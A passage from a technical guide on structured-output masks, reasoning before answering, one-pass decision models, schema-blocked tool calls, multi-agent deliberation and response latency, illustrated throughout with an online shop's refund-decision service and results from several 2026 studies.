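| 7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

If the developer's program can use only valid JSON, the mask did no real harm, since the last two columns are nearly equal. But without a mask, the 7B model gave the right answer 71.2 percent of the time, and about 31 points of that came in a format the program couldn't read. The mask made nearly every reply valid but recovered only about 3 of those points. Most of the other correct but unreadable answers became valid but wrong. A shop that can pass unreadable replies to staff, or extract the answer with a more tolerant program, would lose many correct answers by adding this mask.

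Scoring can't explain the whole disagreement with Lee and colleagues, because they also accepted correct answers in a broken format. On the most similar test, the same 500 mathematics problems in JSON, their six open models lost about 7 points on average without a mask and 11 with one. The mask therefore accounted for about 4 points, more than their overall average of 1.6 but well below Reddy and colleagues' figures. Reddy and colleagues used older models and a schema with a list of steps, and either could contribute to the difference. Nobody has yet run both sets of models with the same schema, prompt and engine.

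### Answer first or reasoning first

In Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), *Thinking Before Constraining*, a formula separates the two ways in which a format can affect an answer. If q is the request, R the reasoning and A the answer, then

P(A | q) = Σ P(A | R, q) × P(R | q)

where the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might write. Suppose the model counts the days since delivery correctly with probability 0.9 and then approves with probability 0.98. With probability 0.1 it miscounts, and then approves with probability 0.10. Overall it approves with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.89. (The numbers are invented.) A mask on the answer can change only the first factor. A mask on the reasoning can also change the second, for example by making a correct calculation less likely.

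A schema with no place for reasoning prevents the model from working through the problem before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues show in *CRANE* (2025) why grammars that permit only final answers weaken reasoning. Lee and colleagues summarise the result as follows: a model restricted to a finite set of answers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another forward pass for each token and can build on its earlier results. It probably doesn't need this to decide whether a delivery was within 30 days, but it might for a case with a partial return, a voucher and two delivery dates.

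The order of the fields decides whether written reasoning can help. Consider this answer:

```json
{"decision": "deny", "reason": "The item arrived 12 days ago, within the 30-day limit."}
```

The model generated "deny" before it wrote the sentence that shows the decision is wrong. It can't go back and change the decision, so a reason written afterward can only explain or contradict it. The reason may still help staff who review the case, but generating it takes extra compute and doesn't make the decision more accurate.

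The simplest improvement is to put the reason first:

```json
{"reason": "The item arrived 12 days ago, within the 30-day limit.", "decision": "approve"}
```

The mask restricts the decision to the three options but leaves the text of the reason almost unrestricted. The order of fields has no meaning in JSON, so a developer should check that the engine follows the order in the schema. A mode that enforces only valid JSON lets the model generate the fields in any order, as seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers.

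In Fan's tests, GPT-4o solved 17 percent of the hard mathematics problems when the schema contained only an answer field and 59 percent when it also had a reasoning field. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy with the answer-only schema, perhaps because no mask prevented it from reasoning outside the JSON. But its score fell from 90 percent with a single reasoning field to 55 percent with the full set of nested fields. For most refund decisions that need some thought, one short reasoning field before the decision is a good starting point, since it takes one call and works with any engine that preserves field order.

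### Reasoning outside the JSON

Smaller models often reason worse inside a JSON string than in ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues compared three designs, all with a mask on the final answer. These are some of the results in percent:

| Task and model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON in the same call | Free reasoning, then JSON in a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
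| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Last letters, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Llama's score on the last-letters task collapses when it reasons inside JSON, while the newer Qwen3-8B does slightly better that way. For Qwen3-8B the difference is only a few points, so a separate step for reasoning outside the JSON may not be worth adding.

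Many current models have a reasoning mode, which produces hidden reasoning before the visible reply. The developer turns it on and applies the mask only to the reply, which can then be just `{"decision": "approve"}`. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open models, this setup significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons with single-call JSON or another format, but lowered it in 11. It helped most in mathematics and gave mixed results on logic puzzles. For a shop that already uses such a model, this is the easiest way to keep reasoning out of the schema.

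A developer whose model has no reasoning mode can get the same separation with two calls. Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. For a refund request it works like this:

1. The model answers without a mask, for example: "The headphones arrived 12 days ago with a cracked case. The policy covers damage for 30 days, so the shop should refund them."
2. The program sends the request and this draft to the same model or a smaller one, with the mask on, and the model writes `{"decision": "approve"}`.

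The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to change. On school mathematics, the method raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15 to 39 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86 to 95 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain came from generating more text, but the method still did better when both approaches had the same token budget. With a draft of only 256 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on competition mathematics.

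The second call can also turn a correct draft into a wrong final answer. This happened to 16 to 27 percent of correct drafts across four models, and the second call rarely corrected a wrong draft. In these tests it had to rewrite a whole list of steps, and copying a single word should be easier. A shop can check for this problem by comparing the draft's conclusion with the final decision on a sample of cases. Any disagreement is a good reason to send the case to staff.

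Making two calls is most useful when a small open model handles difficult cases. Lee and colleagues found that a second call to format the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in only 2, which makes it safer than the reasoning mode. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Reddy and colleagues' method took only 13 percent longer than masking alone on the 500 mathematics problems, but the masked model was also writing out its steps. The slowdown would be much larger for a one-word decision, because a draft of several hundred tokens would take many times as long as a bare "approve".

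### Switching the mask on partway

A single call can also start without a mask and turn it on later. Banerjee and colleagues' method, *CRANE*, adds rules to the grammar so that the model can write free text around its formal answers. The mask turns on when the model writes « and off when it writes ». This improved accuracy by up to 10 points on difficult symbolic reasoning tests. The method suits work that mixes prose with several formal expressions. But Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Thinking Before Constraining* that the model learns about the delimiters only from the prompt, so it isn't guaranteed to put its final answer between them.

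Nguyen and colleagues' own method, In-Writing, uses a trigger token instead. The model reasons without a mask until it produces the trigger, and the software then applies the mask until the answer is complete. The trigger can be an opening brace, but this can interrupt the reasoning, a problem they call premature triggering. If the shop's prompt contains the order record in JSON and the model starts to quote it, the brace would turn on the mask before the model has compared the dates.

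The safer trigger is the end-of-text token. When the model generates this token, the software discards it and turns on the mask, so the model has to add a decision such as `{"decision": "approve"}` before it can stop. The reasoning stays the same as it would have been without a schema. In one of the paper's multiple-choice examples, a model worked out that Bob was dancing with Helga but never named the matching option, and the constrained ending supplied the letter A.

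On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9 percent with this trigger and 48.9 percent when the mask also covered the reasoning. The prompts didn't describe the JSON that In-Writing would require, so the model had to infer the format from the mask and its own reasoning. The unmasked baseline scored 66.2 percent, but the program that extracted its answers looked for a fixed phrase such as "answer is:" and missed answers worded differently. Some of the trigger's advantage over this baseline therefore comes from better answer extraction.

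In-Writing added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer in the later experiments, so it adds less overhead than a second call. It needs an engine that lets the developer control when masking begins, so it is most practical for a team that runs an open model on its own server. The developer should also cap the free reasoning and leave enough tokens for the JSON.

### When a schema prevents tool calls

A refund model may need to look up the order before it decides. Developers provide such lookups as tools, which the model calls by writing a request in a special format. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that an output schema can make these calls impossible. They tested six open models and GPT-5.4 mini on business tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. Without a schema, every model called its tools in every test.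 With a JSON schema switched on, none of the open models called them, while GPT-5.4 mini still did in every test.

Li and colleagues traced the cause in the SGLang engine. The Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, but the schema's grammar requires the reply to begin with a brace. The mask therefore blocks the tag from the first token, however high a probability the model gives it. This explains why a setting that required the model to use a tool had no effect, and why further training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help. Even schemas with one to three fields prevented all calls.

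Each model ran only five times per condition, but when a mask rules out the tag, more runs wouldn't change the outcome. Li and colleagues inspected the masks only for the Qwen format, so the cause in the other open models is less certain. They don't explain why GPT-5.4 mini was unaffected, but OpenAI's service may apply the schema only to the final reply.

The failure is easy to miss because the output still fits the schema. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists of findings. Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results" without searching. Some replies included a field indicating that a search was needed, but no search followed. In the refund service, the model might invent a value for `days_since_delivery` and base its decision on it. A developer should log the number of tool calls and treat a decision as invalid if it depends on a lookup that never happened.

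Li and colleagues solve this by letting the model use tools without a schema in a first call, then adding the results to the context and requesting the JSON in a second call with the tools turned off. This restored tool use to 100 percent and kept every output valid, but it requires an extra call. A grammar that permits either a tool call or the final JSON should also work, though they didn't test one.

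Forcing a tool call can keep the model from reasoning before it answers. Some developers get structured output by defining a function such as `issue_decision` and requiring the model to call it. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini responded to this requirement by writing only the function's arguments, and its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 60 to 10 percent. When GPT-4o could choose whether to call the function, it often wrote its reasoning first and then called the function in the same response, and it was as accurate as when it answered in ordinary prose.

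### Open disagreements

These studies are consistent with the view that a model should reason before it commits to an answer when the task needs several steps, and they give little reason to expect harm from a mask on a short, clearly worded choice. Beyond these two points, the results conflict, even for masks that apply only to the answer. Reddy and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. It scored 63.2 percent with a free answer, 51.2 percent with a mask on the answer after its reasoning, and 62.6 percent when drafting and rewriting were split into two calls. Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss when they turned on the mask after the reasoning.

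The two groups also disagree about tighter schemas. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose when they restricted the answer to plausible values, such as whole numbers in school mathematics. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field from text to an integer on the same kind of problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 63.0 percent. Their mask also covered the reasoning steps, but the steps had the same format in both versions, so masking them doesn't obviously explain the drop.

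A developer can find out whether the mask affects decisions for one schema and one model without resolving the general dispute. They can take a few hundred past requests with known correct decisions and run the same prompt with and without the mask, reading the unmasked replies by hand so that a correct decision in a broken format still counts. If the results differ, a third run with a reasoning field before the decision will show whether the model needed more space to reason before deciding.

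## Time and accuracy of one-pass decisions and multi-step deliberation

A few hundred tokens of reasoning can correct a wrong refund decision, but the customer has to wait while the model writes them. A decision model answers after a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning. Whether reasoning is worth the wait depends on how much time it adds and how many decisions it would correct.

### What the response time consists of

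For a single call, the time from request to answer is roughly

T = T_input + n × (t_token + t_mask) + T_network

T_input is the time the model needs to read the prompt, n is the number of tokens it writes, and t_token is the time per token. The term t_mask is the mask computation time that the software can't overlap with the forward pass, and T_network is the time the request and response spend in transit. For a simple schema, t_mask is tens of microseconds at most, which is negligible when a token takes several milliseconds.

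At 25 milliseconds per token, writing takes this long, not counting input and network:

| What the models write | Tokens, one after another | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| A one-token code | 1 | 0.025 s |
| A JSON answer | 20 | 0.5 s |
| Reasoning | 1,000 | 25 s |
| Three agents, two rounds, 300 tokens each per round, taking turns | 1,800 | 45 s |
| The same agents, all writing at once in each round | 600 | 15 s |

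Running the agents in parallel cuts the wait to a third, but they still write 1,800 tokens in total, and no agent can respond to another within a round. Real times would be somewhat longer than those in the table, because each agent has to read what the others wrote in the second round, and a server usually generates each reply more slowly when it handles several at once.

A one-pass decision removes the middle term of the formula, leaving the time for input and network. A shop that sends a ten-page refund policy with every request therefore waits for the model to process it each time, unless the server keeps the processed policy in a cache. OpenAI added such a cache when it opened its Decisions API to all customers, and it charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026).

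### Measured response times

The clearest measurement comes from InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* (September 2026), for which Mark Bartlett ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on a single consumer graphics card. The model classified 47 messages by filling in three fields, each with four possible labels. It either wrote its answer in one of four formats or chose the labels from their probabilities without writing anything.

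| Output | Tokens written | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen in one pass | 0 | 0.298 s |
| Bare labels | 4.5 | 0.392 s |
| Compact JSON | 19.7 | 0.782 s |
| JSON with line breaks and indentation | 28.1 | 0.997 s |
| JSON with a one-sentence reason | 52.8 | 1.637 s |

Response times for the four written formats fit a straight line of 0.275 seconds plus 25.8 milliseconds per token. Choosing took about as long as the line predicts for zero tokens, so all the time saved came from not writing tokens. Choosing was 5.5 times as fast as writing JSON with a reason, but only 1.3 times as fast as writing bare labels. The line predicts 0.30 seconds for a single token such as "approve", so a shop that already gets a one-token answer from its own model would save almost no time by switching to this method.

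Choosing didn't make the model more accurate. The model got all three fields right for 21 messages when choosing and 23 when writing compact JSON. The two methods differed in correctness on only four messages, so the gap could easily be chance. Bartlett suspected that choosing did worse on the third field because the model scored each field without seeing the others. A second version filled in the first two fields before the model chose the third, but the score stayed at 21.

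The vendors report much larger gains. Almeida gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models, and estimates that Jev is 40 to 200 times as fast at the same level of intelligence on suitable questions. TypeSafe hosts the service on the US West Coast and generally ran its published tests from laptops there, which keeps network time short. The range for the frontier models comes from an outside benchmark, and Almeida's comparison doesn't give the number of tokens those models wrote. At 25 milliseconds per token, a model could write about 13,000 tokens in 329 seconds, so the slowest times probably reflect long reasoning rather than a short JSON answer.

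Outside researchers have confirmed the figure for Jev itself. Deußer and colleagues measured a mean of 0.36 seconds per request, including network time, while sending 32 requests at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported about 0.2 seconds in *What Can't Jev Decide?*. Extra questions about the same text add few input tokens. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, a request with 28 yes-or-no questions averaged 765 input tokens, compared with 559 for a text classification request with one question.

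OpenAI advertised the beta version of its Decisions API as ten times faster than the Responses API, its usual interface for written answers. At general release, it claimed "up to" ten times faster for the same model. According to UA.News, OpenAI's Nikunj Handa told TechCrunch that the time for some tasks had dropped from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. The language-tutoring company Speak reported a drop from 1.4 to 0.13 seconds.

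None of these reports gives the number of tokens the slower calls generated. On Bartlett's graphics card, choosing would be ten times as fast only if the alternative generated about 105 tokens. If those calls produced long JSON, or reasons that nobody read, the developers could have saved much of the time by asking the same model for less text. A fair test would compare the decision service with an ordinary model that answers with a single constrained token.

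Price differs even more than time. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the average 630-token request in Deußer and colleagues' tests cost less than 0.003 cents. At Almeida's price range for ordinary models, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cost between 0.1 and 5 cents. This difference adds up for a company that classifies a billion messages, but one wrong decision on a 45-euro refund would cost a shop far more than the reasoning.

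### Looking up a record and combining several

Yang and colleagues tested Jev and 23 configurations of open models that work similarly. To find out which decisions a single forward pass gets wrong, they built a benchmark in which they could change one property of a question at a time. A program computed each correct answer. Every wrong option also appeared somewhere in the text, so a model couldn't rule it out without reading.

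The benchmark has three kinds of task. In retrieval, the model finds one user's access code among other records or in the middle of unrelated essays. In selection, it answers the same question by choosing from between 2 and 64 codes. In state tracking, it reads a dated log of users joining and leaving projects, then reports either what happened to a particular user on one day or which projects that user belongs to at the end. The log is the same in both cases, but only the final state requires the model to combine updates.

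Jev answered every retrieval, selection and single-day question correctly, with texts of up to 20,000 tokens and up to 64 options. On questions about the final state, accuracy dropped as soon as the user had two updates, and with sixteen updates it was between 53 and 80 percent, depending on the length of the log. In 134 of the 145 wrong answers, Jev chose a state that had been true earlier, usually because it had missed later updates. The same error could occur with a shop order that a customer returned in part, exchanged and then returned again. Jev could identify what happened on any given day but might still be wrong about what the customer now has.

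The table compares Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, which answered either in one pass or after writing out its reasoning. The figures are percentages for texts of up to 8,000 tokens:

| Question | Jev | Qwen, one pass | Qwen with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on one day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final state, two or more updates | 84 | 77 | 96 |
| Final state, sixteen updates | 64 | 77 | 100 |
| Final state, with a correct summary added | 100 | 100 | 100 |
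| Final state, with an outdated summary added | 58 | 42 | 83 |
| Correct summaries accepted | 92 | 51 | 99 |
| Outdated summaries rejected | 70 | 74 | 95 |

Rewording the question didn't help. On logs with sixteen updates, Jev's accuracy was 61 percent with the original question and 54 to 64 percent when it was asked to think step by step, given a description of the procedure or warned about the error. But when Yang and colleagues removed all other users' entries from the log, Jev answered every question correctly. When they kept those entries and moved the target user's to the end, accuracy was 64 percent. Then replacing the other users' entries with essay text of the same length raised it to 99 percent. Other users' similar records therefore cause the failure, rather than the log's length or the scattering of the target user's entries.

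Yang and colleagues note that nobody can extract one user's history from a real log by hand. An online shop seldom needs to, because its database can select the records for one order number before the model receives any input. This probably takes less work and compute than any other improvement in the study, since it needs one line of code and no extra tokens.

Another remedy is to compute the current state beforehand and add it to the log as a one-line summary. Jev answered every question correctly when the summary was up to date. When the summary left out the last update, Jev followed the summary in 61 to 100 percent of the cases where the outdated state was among the options, even though the log contradicted it. This happened more often in longer logs, rising from 68 percent at 1,000 tokens to 93 percent at 20,000. When Yang and colleagues asked directly whether a summary was correct,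 Jev rejected 62 percent of outdated summaries across all lengths. In logs of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens where the summary left out one of two updates, it rejected at most 7 percent.

This matters for any system that passes notes from one step to the next. If an earlier step recorded "no refund paid so far" and the shop has since paid one, a later decision may approve a second payment. Reasoning reduced this risk considerably, but Qwen still gave the wrong final state in 17 percent of cases when given an outdated summary.

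Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev can't make decisions that a language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. This conclusion may be too strong for state tracking. OpenJev-27B, one of the open models they tested, answers in a single pass and reached 95 percent on questions with two or more updates, almost the same as Qwen with reasoning, so a model can evidently do some state tracking in one forward pass. Checking a summary seems harder, since OpenJev-27B rejected only 56 percent of the outdated ones. Each combination of settings had only ten scenarios, with the options in three different orders, so small differences between models mean little.

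### Real decisions that need reasoning

The second part of the study used 1,131 existing questions with fixed options, including biomedical questions (PubMedQA), bank customers' messages to sort into 77 categories (Banking77), and JevBench, a set written for decision models. The hard part of JevBench applies policies, dates and rules with several steps, so it is the closest to a difficult refund case. Yang and colleagues set aside 300 questions about how helpful a text was, because no model clearly beat always guessing the most common rating. These are the results in percent for the rest:

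| Questions | Jev | Qwen, one pass | Qwen, written answer | Qwen, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JevBench, hard (111) | 71.2 | 66.7 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| PubMedQA (300) | 92.0 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Banking77 (300) | 80.3 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| All, including easier JevBench (831) | 86.0 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 88.9 |

On the biomedical questions and the bank messages, Jev did at least as well as Qwen with reasoning, in a fraction of the time. On the hard JevBench questions, Jev scored 26 points lower. Qwen did just as well on those questions with its reasoning mode off, when it could still write up to 4,096 tokens in its visible reply. A developer can therefore probably get most of the benefit of deliberation from an ordinary model that has some space to write before it answers.

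Yang and colleagues measured how much reasoning a question needs by the median number of tokens Qwen wrote in reasoning mode before a correct answer, over ten attempts. They excluded 93 questions that Qwen answered correctly in at most half of its attempts, and argue that their official answers are disputed. On 68 of the 93, Jev gave the same supposedly wrong answer as most of Qwen's attempts. On the remaining 738 questions, Jev's accuracy was 99 percent when Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens and fell to 50 percent when Qwen needed more than 4,000. Qwen with reasoning stayed above 94 percent throughout, though the exclusions favor it because they removed the questions it usually got wrong.

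At 25 milliseconds per token, 250 tokens take about 6 seconds and 4,000 take 100. The questions on which Jev does worst are therefore also the ones on which reasoning is slowest. For those that Qwen answered correctly in one pass, Jev's accuracy was 97.5 percent, and for the others it was 73.9 percent. If a share r of a shop's requests needs reasoning, and these rates carry over, the expected accuracy of one-pass decisions is

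0.975 × (1 − r) + 0.739 × r

In the study, r was about 0.12, which gives 94.6 percent. If r were 0.5, the result would be about 86 percent. A shop can estimate r by running a few hundred old requests through one model with and without reasoning, and counting how often reasoning corrects a wrong answer. The 73.9 percent is a rough figure because only 92 questions needed reasoning by this definition.

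Building a decision model on a reasoning model doesn't appear to help. Yang and colleagues trained an open decision model, Kev, from an ordinary version of Qwen3.5 and from a version trained to reason before answering. On the real questions, both decision models scored about 87 percent at 4 billion parameters and 90 percent at 9 billion. On the final-state questions, the one built from the reasoning version did worse. Reasoning training seems to help only when the model can write out its reasoning.

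### A series of single decisions

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it sees next. If every decision is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n are right is pⁿ. If p is 95 percent, the chance that 20 decisions are all right is 36 percent. Real agents can do better because they can correct some mistakes, or worse because one mistake can lead to another.

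Deußer and colleagues tested this with five games. At every step the model received a description of the situation and a list of legal actions, and the program carried out the one with the highest probability. The open models answered in one pass too, with reasoning turned off. These are the success rates in percent:

| Game | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
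| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 35.1 | 54.5 | 6.7 | 90.3 |
| TextWorld (exploring, finding, cooking) | 42.2 | 51.1 | 12.2 | 100 |
| BabyAI-Text (moving around a grid) | 20.8 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 13.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 74.8 |
| Blackjack | 42.6 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 44.0 |

Jev came close to the best possible result only in blackjack, where all the information it needs is visible. It made the optimal choice in 90 percent of decisions. However, luck decides most hands, and simply never risking a total above 21 also won 42.6 percent of hands.

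In the household tasks, Jev mostly failed by repeating itself. Almost 45 percent of its steps repeated one of the previous two and got the same result, compared with under 2 percent for the reference player. In 21 of the 134 games, it repeated one action ten or more times in a row with the same result, even though each request listed everything it had already tried. In the grid game, it kept walking into walls and objects. It picked the same action as the reference player 52 percent of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7 percent of the time from the seventh step on, which is worse than choosing at random.

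A refund agent that behaved like this might open the same order record ten times without reaching a decision. At 0.36 seconds per request, the average of 38 steps in a household game takes about 14 seconds. In that time, a model could generate more than 500 tokens of reasoning at 25 milliseconds each. An agent that keeps repeating steps can therefore lose the time that fast decisions were meant to save.

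In TextWorld, the models also lost games through irreversible mistakes. In 9 of the 15 cooking games that Jev failed to solve, it cooked an ingredient in a way the recipe didn't call for. Qwen lost 8 of the 10 easy cooking games by cooking ingredients that the recipe left raw, whereas Jev won all 10. Checking such a decision afterward is too late, as it is for a refund that a shop has already paid out.

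On the ice, each move can slip to either side, so the safest route often runs along a wall and sometimes leads away from the goal. But Jev moved right or down, toward the goal, in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions. Explaining the right strategy in the request didn't help, but listing the squares where each move might end, as part of each option, largely fixed the problem. Deußer and colleagues conclude that such a model chooses well among options whose consequences are stated, while the surrounding program should keep track of what has already happened.

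For the shop, this means writing "approve: pays 45 euros now and closes the case" rather than "approve", and having the program record which lookups it has made. If a lookup has changed nothing twice, the program can remove it from the options so the model can't choose it again. The tests don't show whether reasoning would fix the loops, because none of the models was allowed to reason.

### Several agents checking one another

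Deliberation can also involve several models, each of which might notice errors that others miss. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one model, which had all the information, had to assign ten kitchen tasks to three workers. While checking its plan in writing, the model noted that three tasks would take the first worker 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 units of time when only 6 were available, and marked the assignment as not OK. It still gave that worker all three tasks in its final JSON.

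The answer was valid but wrong, and it contradicted the model's own reasoning. When three agents worked on the same problem, each checked the proposals against its own limits. One rejected a plan that exceeded its resources, and the group avoided that plan.

Wang and colleagues picked this case to explain an exception. Their study used 180 problems in planning menus and assigning tasks. It compared a group of agents, who each saw only part of the information and could talk for up to six rounds, with a single agent that received all the information and decided in one round. Testing seven models on three kinds of problem, with and without calculation tools, gave 42 comparisons. The single agent scored higher in 35, and all seven exceptions involved assigning tasks.

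This comparison changes both the information and the number of agents. For four models, Wang and colleagues therefore also let several agents discuss the task assignments after giving every agent all the information. The table shows the average score without tools, where 100 is the best possible plan and a plan that breaks a limit scores 0:

| Model | Several agents, partial information | One agent, full information | Several agents, full information |
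|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

With the same information, discussion raised every model's score, by between 4 points for GPT-5.1 and 21 points for GLM-4.7. For the two strongest models, however, giving one agent all the information helped more than adding discussion. A shop should therefore first make sure its model sees the whole order record and the policy. Splitting the information between a "customer agent" and a "shop agent" creates a communication problem.

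The gain from discussion also required many more tokens. Three agents talking for six rounds take up to 18 turns, and in each turn an agent may call the model up to four times, to estimate the situation, plan, decide on the current proposal and write a message. If each turn used only 300 tokens, 18 turns would use 5,400 tokens and take 135 seconds at 25 milliseconds per token. Many discussions end earlier, because the agents stop once they reach a decision.

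Wang and colleagues did not hold total computation equal, so their results don't show whether the benefit came from using several agents or from writing more. A single agent might do as well if it could use 5,400 tokens to check its plan, or make several independent plans and keep the best. Reddy and colleagues' drafting test used equal token budgets, but it doesn't answer this question because it involved no discussion between agents. A fair test for the refund service would give one agent and three agents the same total token budget and the same order records.

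Ordinary code would have caught the kitchen error without any discussion, since it only has to add three numbers and compare the sum with 6. But this helps only if the model uses the result. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a solver that computes the best plan from the agent's own estimate of the situation. In the task assignments, GPT-5.1's final plan never exactly matched the solver's. The solver's plans would have scored 96.7 on average, while the agents' own plans scored 76.1. Where code can compute the answer, as with a refund limit or a deadline in days, the program should apply the result directly instead of giving it to the model as advice.

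### Correct but too late

Some decisions are useful only if they arrive in time. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Some dialogs and login requests disappear by themselves, and an agent may still be writing its answer when the window closes. The paper therefore counts an action as successful only if it is correct and arrives before the deadline.

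In the main test, an agent had to press whichever of three keys an on-screen message specified. An ordinary agent looked at the screenshot, wrote its answer and pressed the key, with a median delay of 567 milliseconds. When it had 650 milliseconds to respond, it succeeded in 21 of 42 trials. It never pressed a wrong key, so all its failures were late or missing actions.

The alternative moved most of the writing to the quiet time before the message. It worked like this:

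1. The model wrote a small plan in advance, listing each message that might appear and the key to press for it. A mask enforced the JSON schema of the plan.
2. When the screen changed, the same model wrote a short JSON answer naming the entry that matched.
3. The program pressed the prepared key, unless the deadline had passed or nothing matched.

This reduced the median delay to about 325 milliseconds and raised the success rate to 33 of 42. With a shorter window of 500 milliseconds, the prepared agent succeeded 28 times and the ordinary agent never did. Another version predicted two steps ahead but still wrote its answer after the message appeared, and it failed in every trial.

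The prepared agent wrote 3.2 times as many tokens in total, and a plan took a median of 1.8 seconds, so the method needs enough quiet time beforehand for planning. Five of its nine failures were correct choices that came too late. The short answer averaged 59 tokens and included a reason. With a one-token code for each entry, some of those five choices would probably have arrived in time, because writing fewer tokens takes less time. Bartlett's model was likewise fastest when it wrote nothing.

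The advantage reappeared with a second model of similar design, but four other models failed because they were too slow, wrote unusable plans or matched the wrong entry. On 39 tasks from an outside benchmark, the prepared agent solved 6 and the ordinary agent solved 7. The prepared agent did better when the possible responses were known in advance, while the ordinary agent did better when a task took several steps or depended on a value or screen position that appeared only later.

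If lateness and correctness are independent, the share of decisions that are both correct and on time is the accuracy times the probability of meeting the deadline. On the questions that needed reasoning in the study by Yang and colleagues, Jev was right 73.9 percent of the time and Qwen with reasoning 97.3 percent. If Jev is always on time, Qwen with reasoning does better only if it meets the deadline in more than about 76 percent of cases (73.9/97.3). The true threshold is probably higher, because answers to hard questions take longer and miss the deadline more often.

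A customer who emails a refund request won't notice a 25-second delay, so the shop has no reason to accept lower accuracy for speed. Delays matter more on the phone, where a caller will notice even a three-second pause. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI has connected its Decisions API to a voice model, so an application can decide while the caller is still speaking whether to ask another question or bring in a human operator. Video games allow even less time. In JevMan, a benchmark in which a model plays Pac-Man, the model must decide at each junction within a few hundred milliseconds. RBC-Ukraine reports that the latest version of Jev leads the ranking.

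The program also needs a rule for decisions that miss the deadline. In the refund service, "escalate" is the natural default, since it neither pays the refund nor refuses it. The program should log these cases separately from those in which the model chose "escalate", so that a slow server isn't mistaken for a rise in difficult requests.

### Faster hardware

Faster chips shorten the time a model takes to write tokens but not the time data takes to travel over the network, so they speed up reasoning far more than one-pass decisions. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-center processor. The model wrote a token every 2.15 milliseconds for a single user and every 5.35 milliseconds when twelve users shared the processor. They estimate that a chip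 their company, Exstill, has designed around a single model architecture would take 0.05 milliseconds per token with twelve users.

The formula gives these writing times for the earlier examples:

| What the models write | 25 ms per token | 2.15 ms per token | 50 µs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON answer, 20 tokens | 0.5 s | 0.04 s | 0.001 s |
| Reasoning, 1,000 tokens | 25 s | 2.2 s | 0.05 s |
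| Three agents taking turns, 1,800 tokens | 45 s | 3.9 s | 0.09 s |

The columns describe different models. The first is close to the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card, while the others apply to much smaller models, which may reason less well. Nobody has yet manufactured the Exstill chip, and its figures come from simulated circuits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa acknowledge that better-tuned software on the B300 would cut their reported advantage by about half. For large models, they expect the chip to help by drafting tokens that the large model checks, with a simulated speedup of up to 6.6 times for a single user. At that speedup, 25 seconds of reasoning would take about 4.

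At 50 microseconds per token, replacing a JSON answer with a one-pass decision would save a thousandth of a second, which no customer or program would notice. But llguidance takes about 50 microseconds to compute an average mask, so masking would double the time per token if the software couldn't compute the mask during the forward pass. Faster engines such as Parser Stack Classification would then be worth their long preparation time.

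Decision services are also getting faster. Handa has suggested that a response time of about 60 milliseconds would let a service analyse every frame of a video. At that speed, sending requests one at a time covers only about 17 frames per second, so ordinary video would need several requests at once.

For refunds, accurate reasoning will matter more than saving a few milliseconds. If the chip performs as estimated, a model could write 1,000 tokens of reasoning in less time than Jev now takes to return a single decision. The shop would then have little reason to skip reasoning for speed, if a model small enough to run on the chip can apply the refund policy correctly.

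## Writing the options and deciding when to hand off

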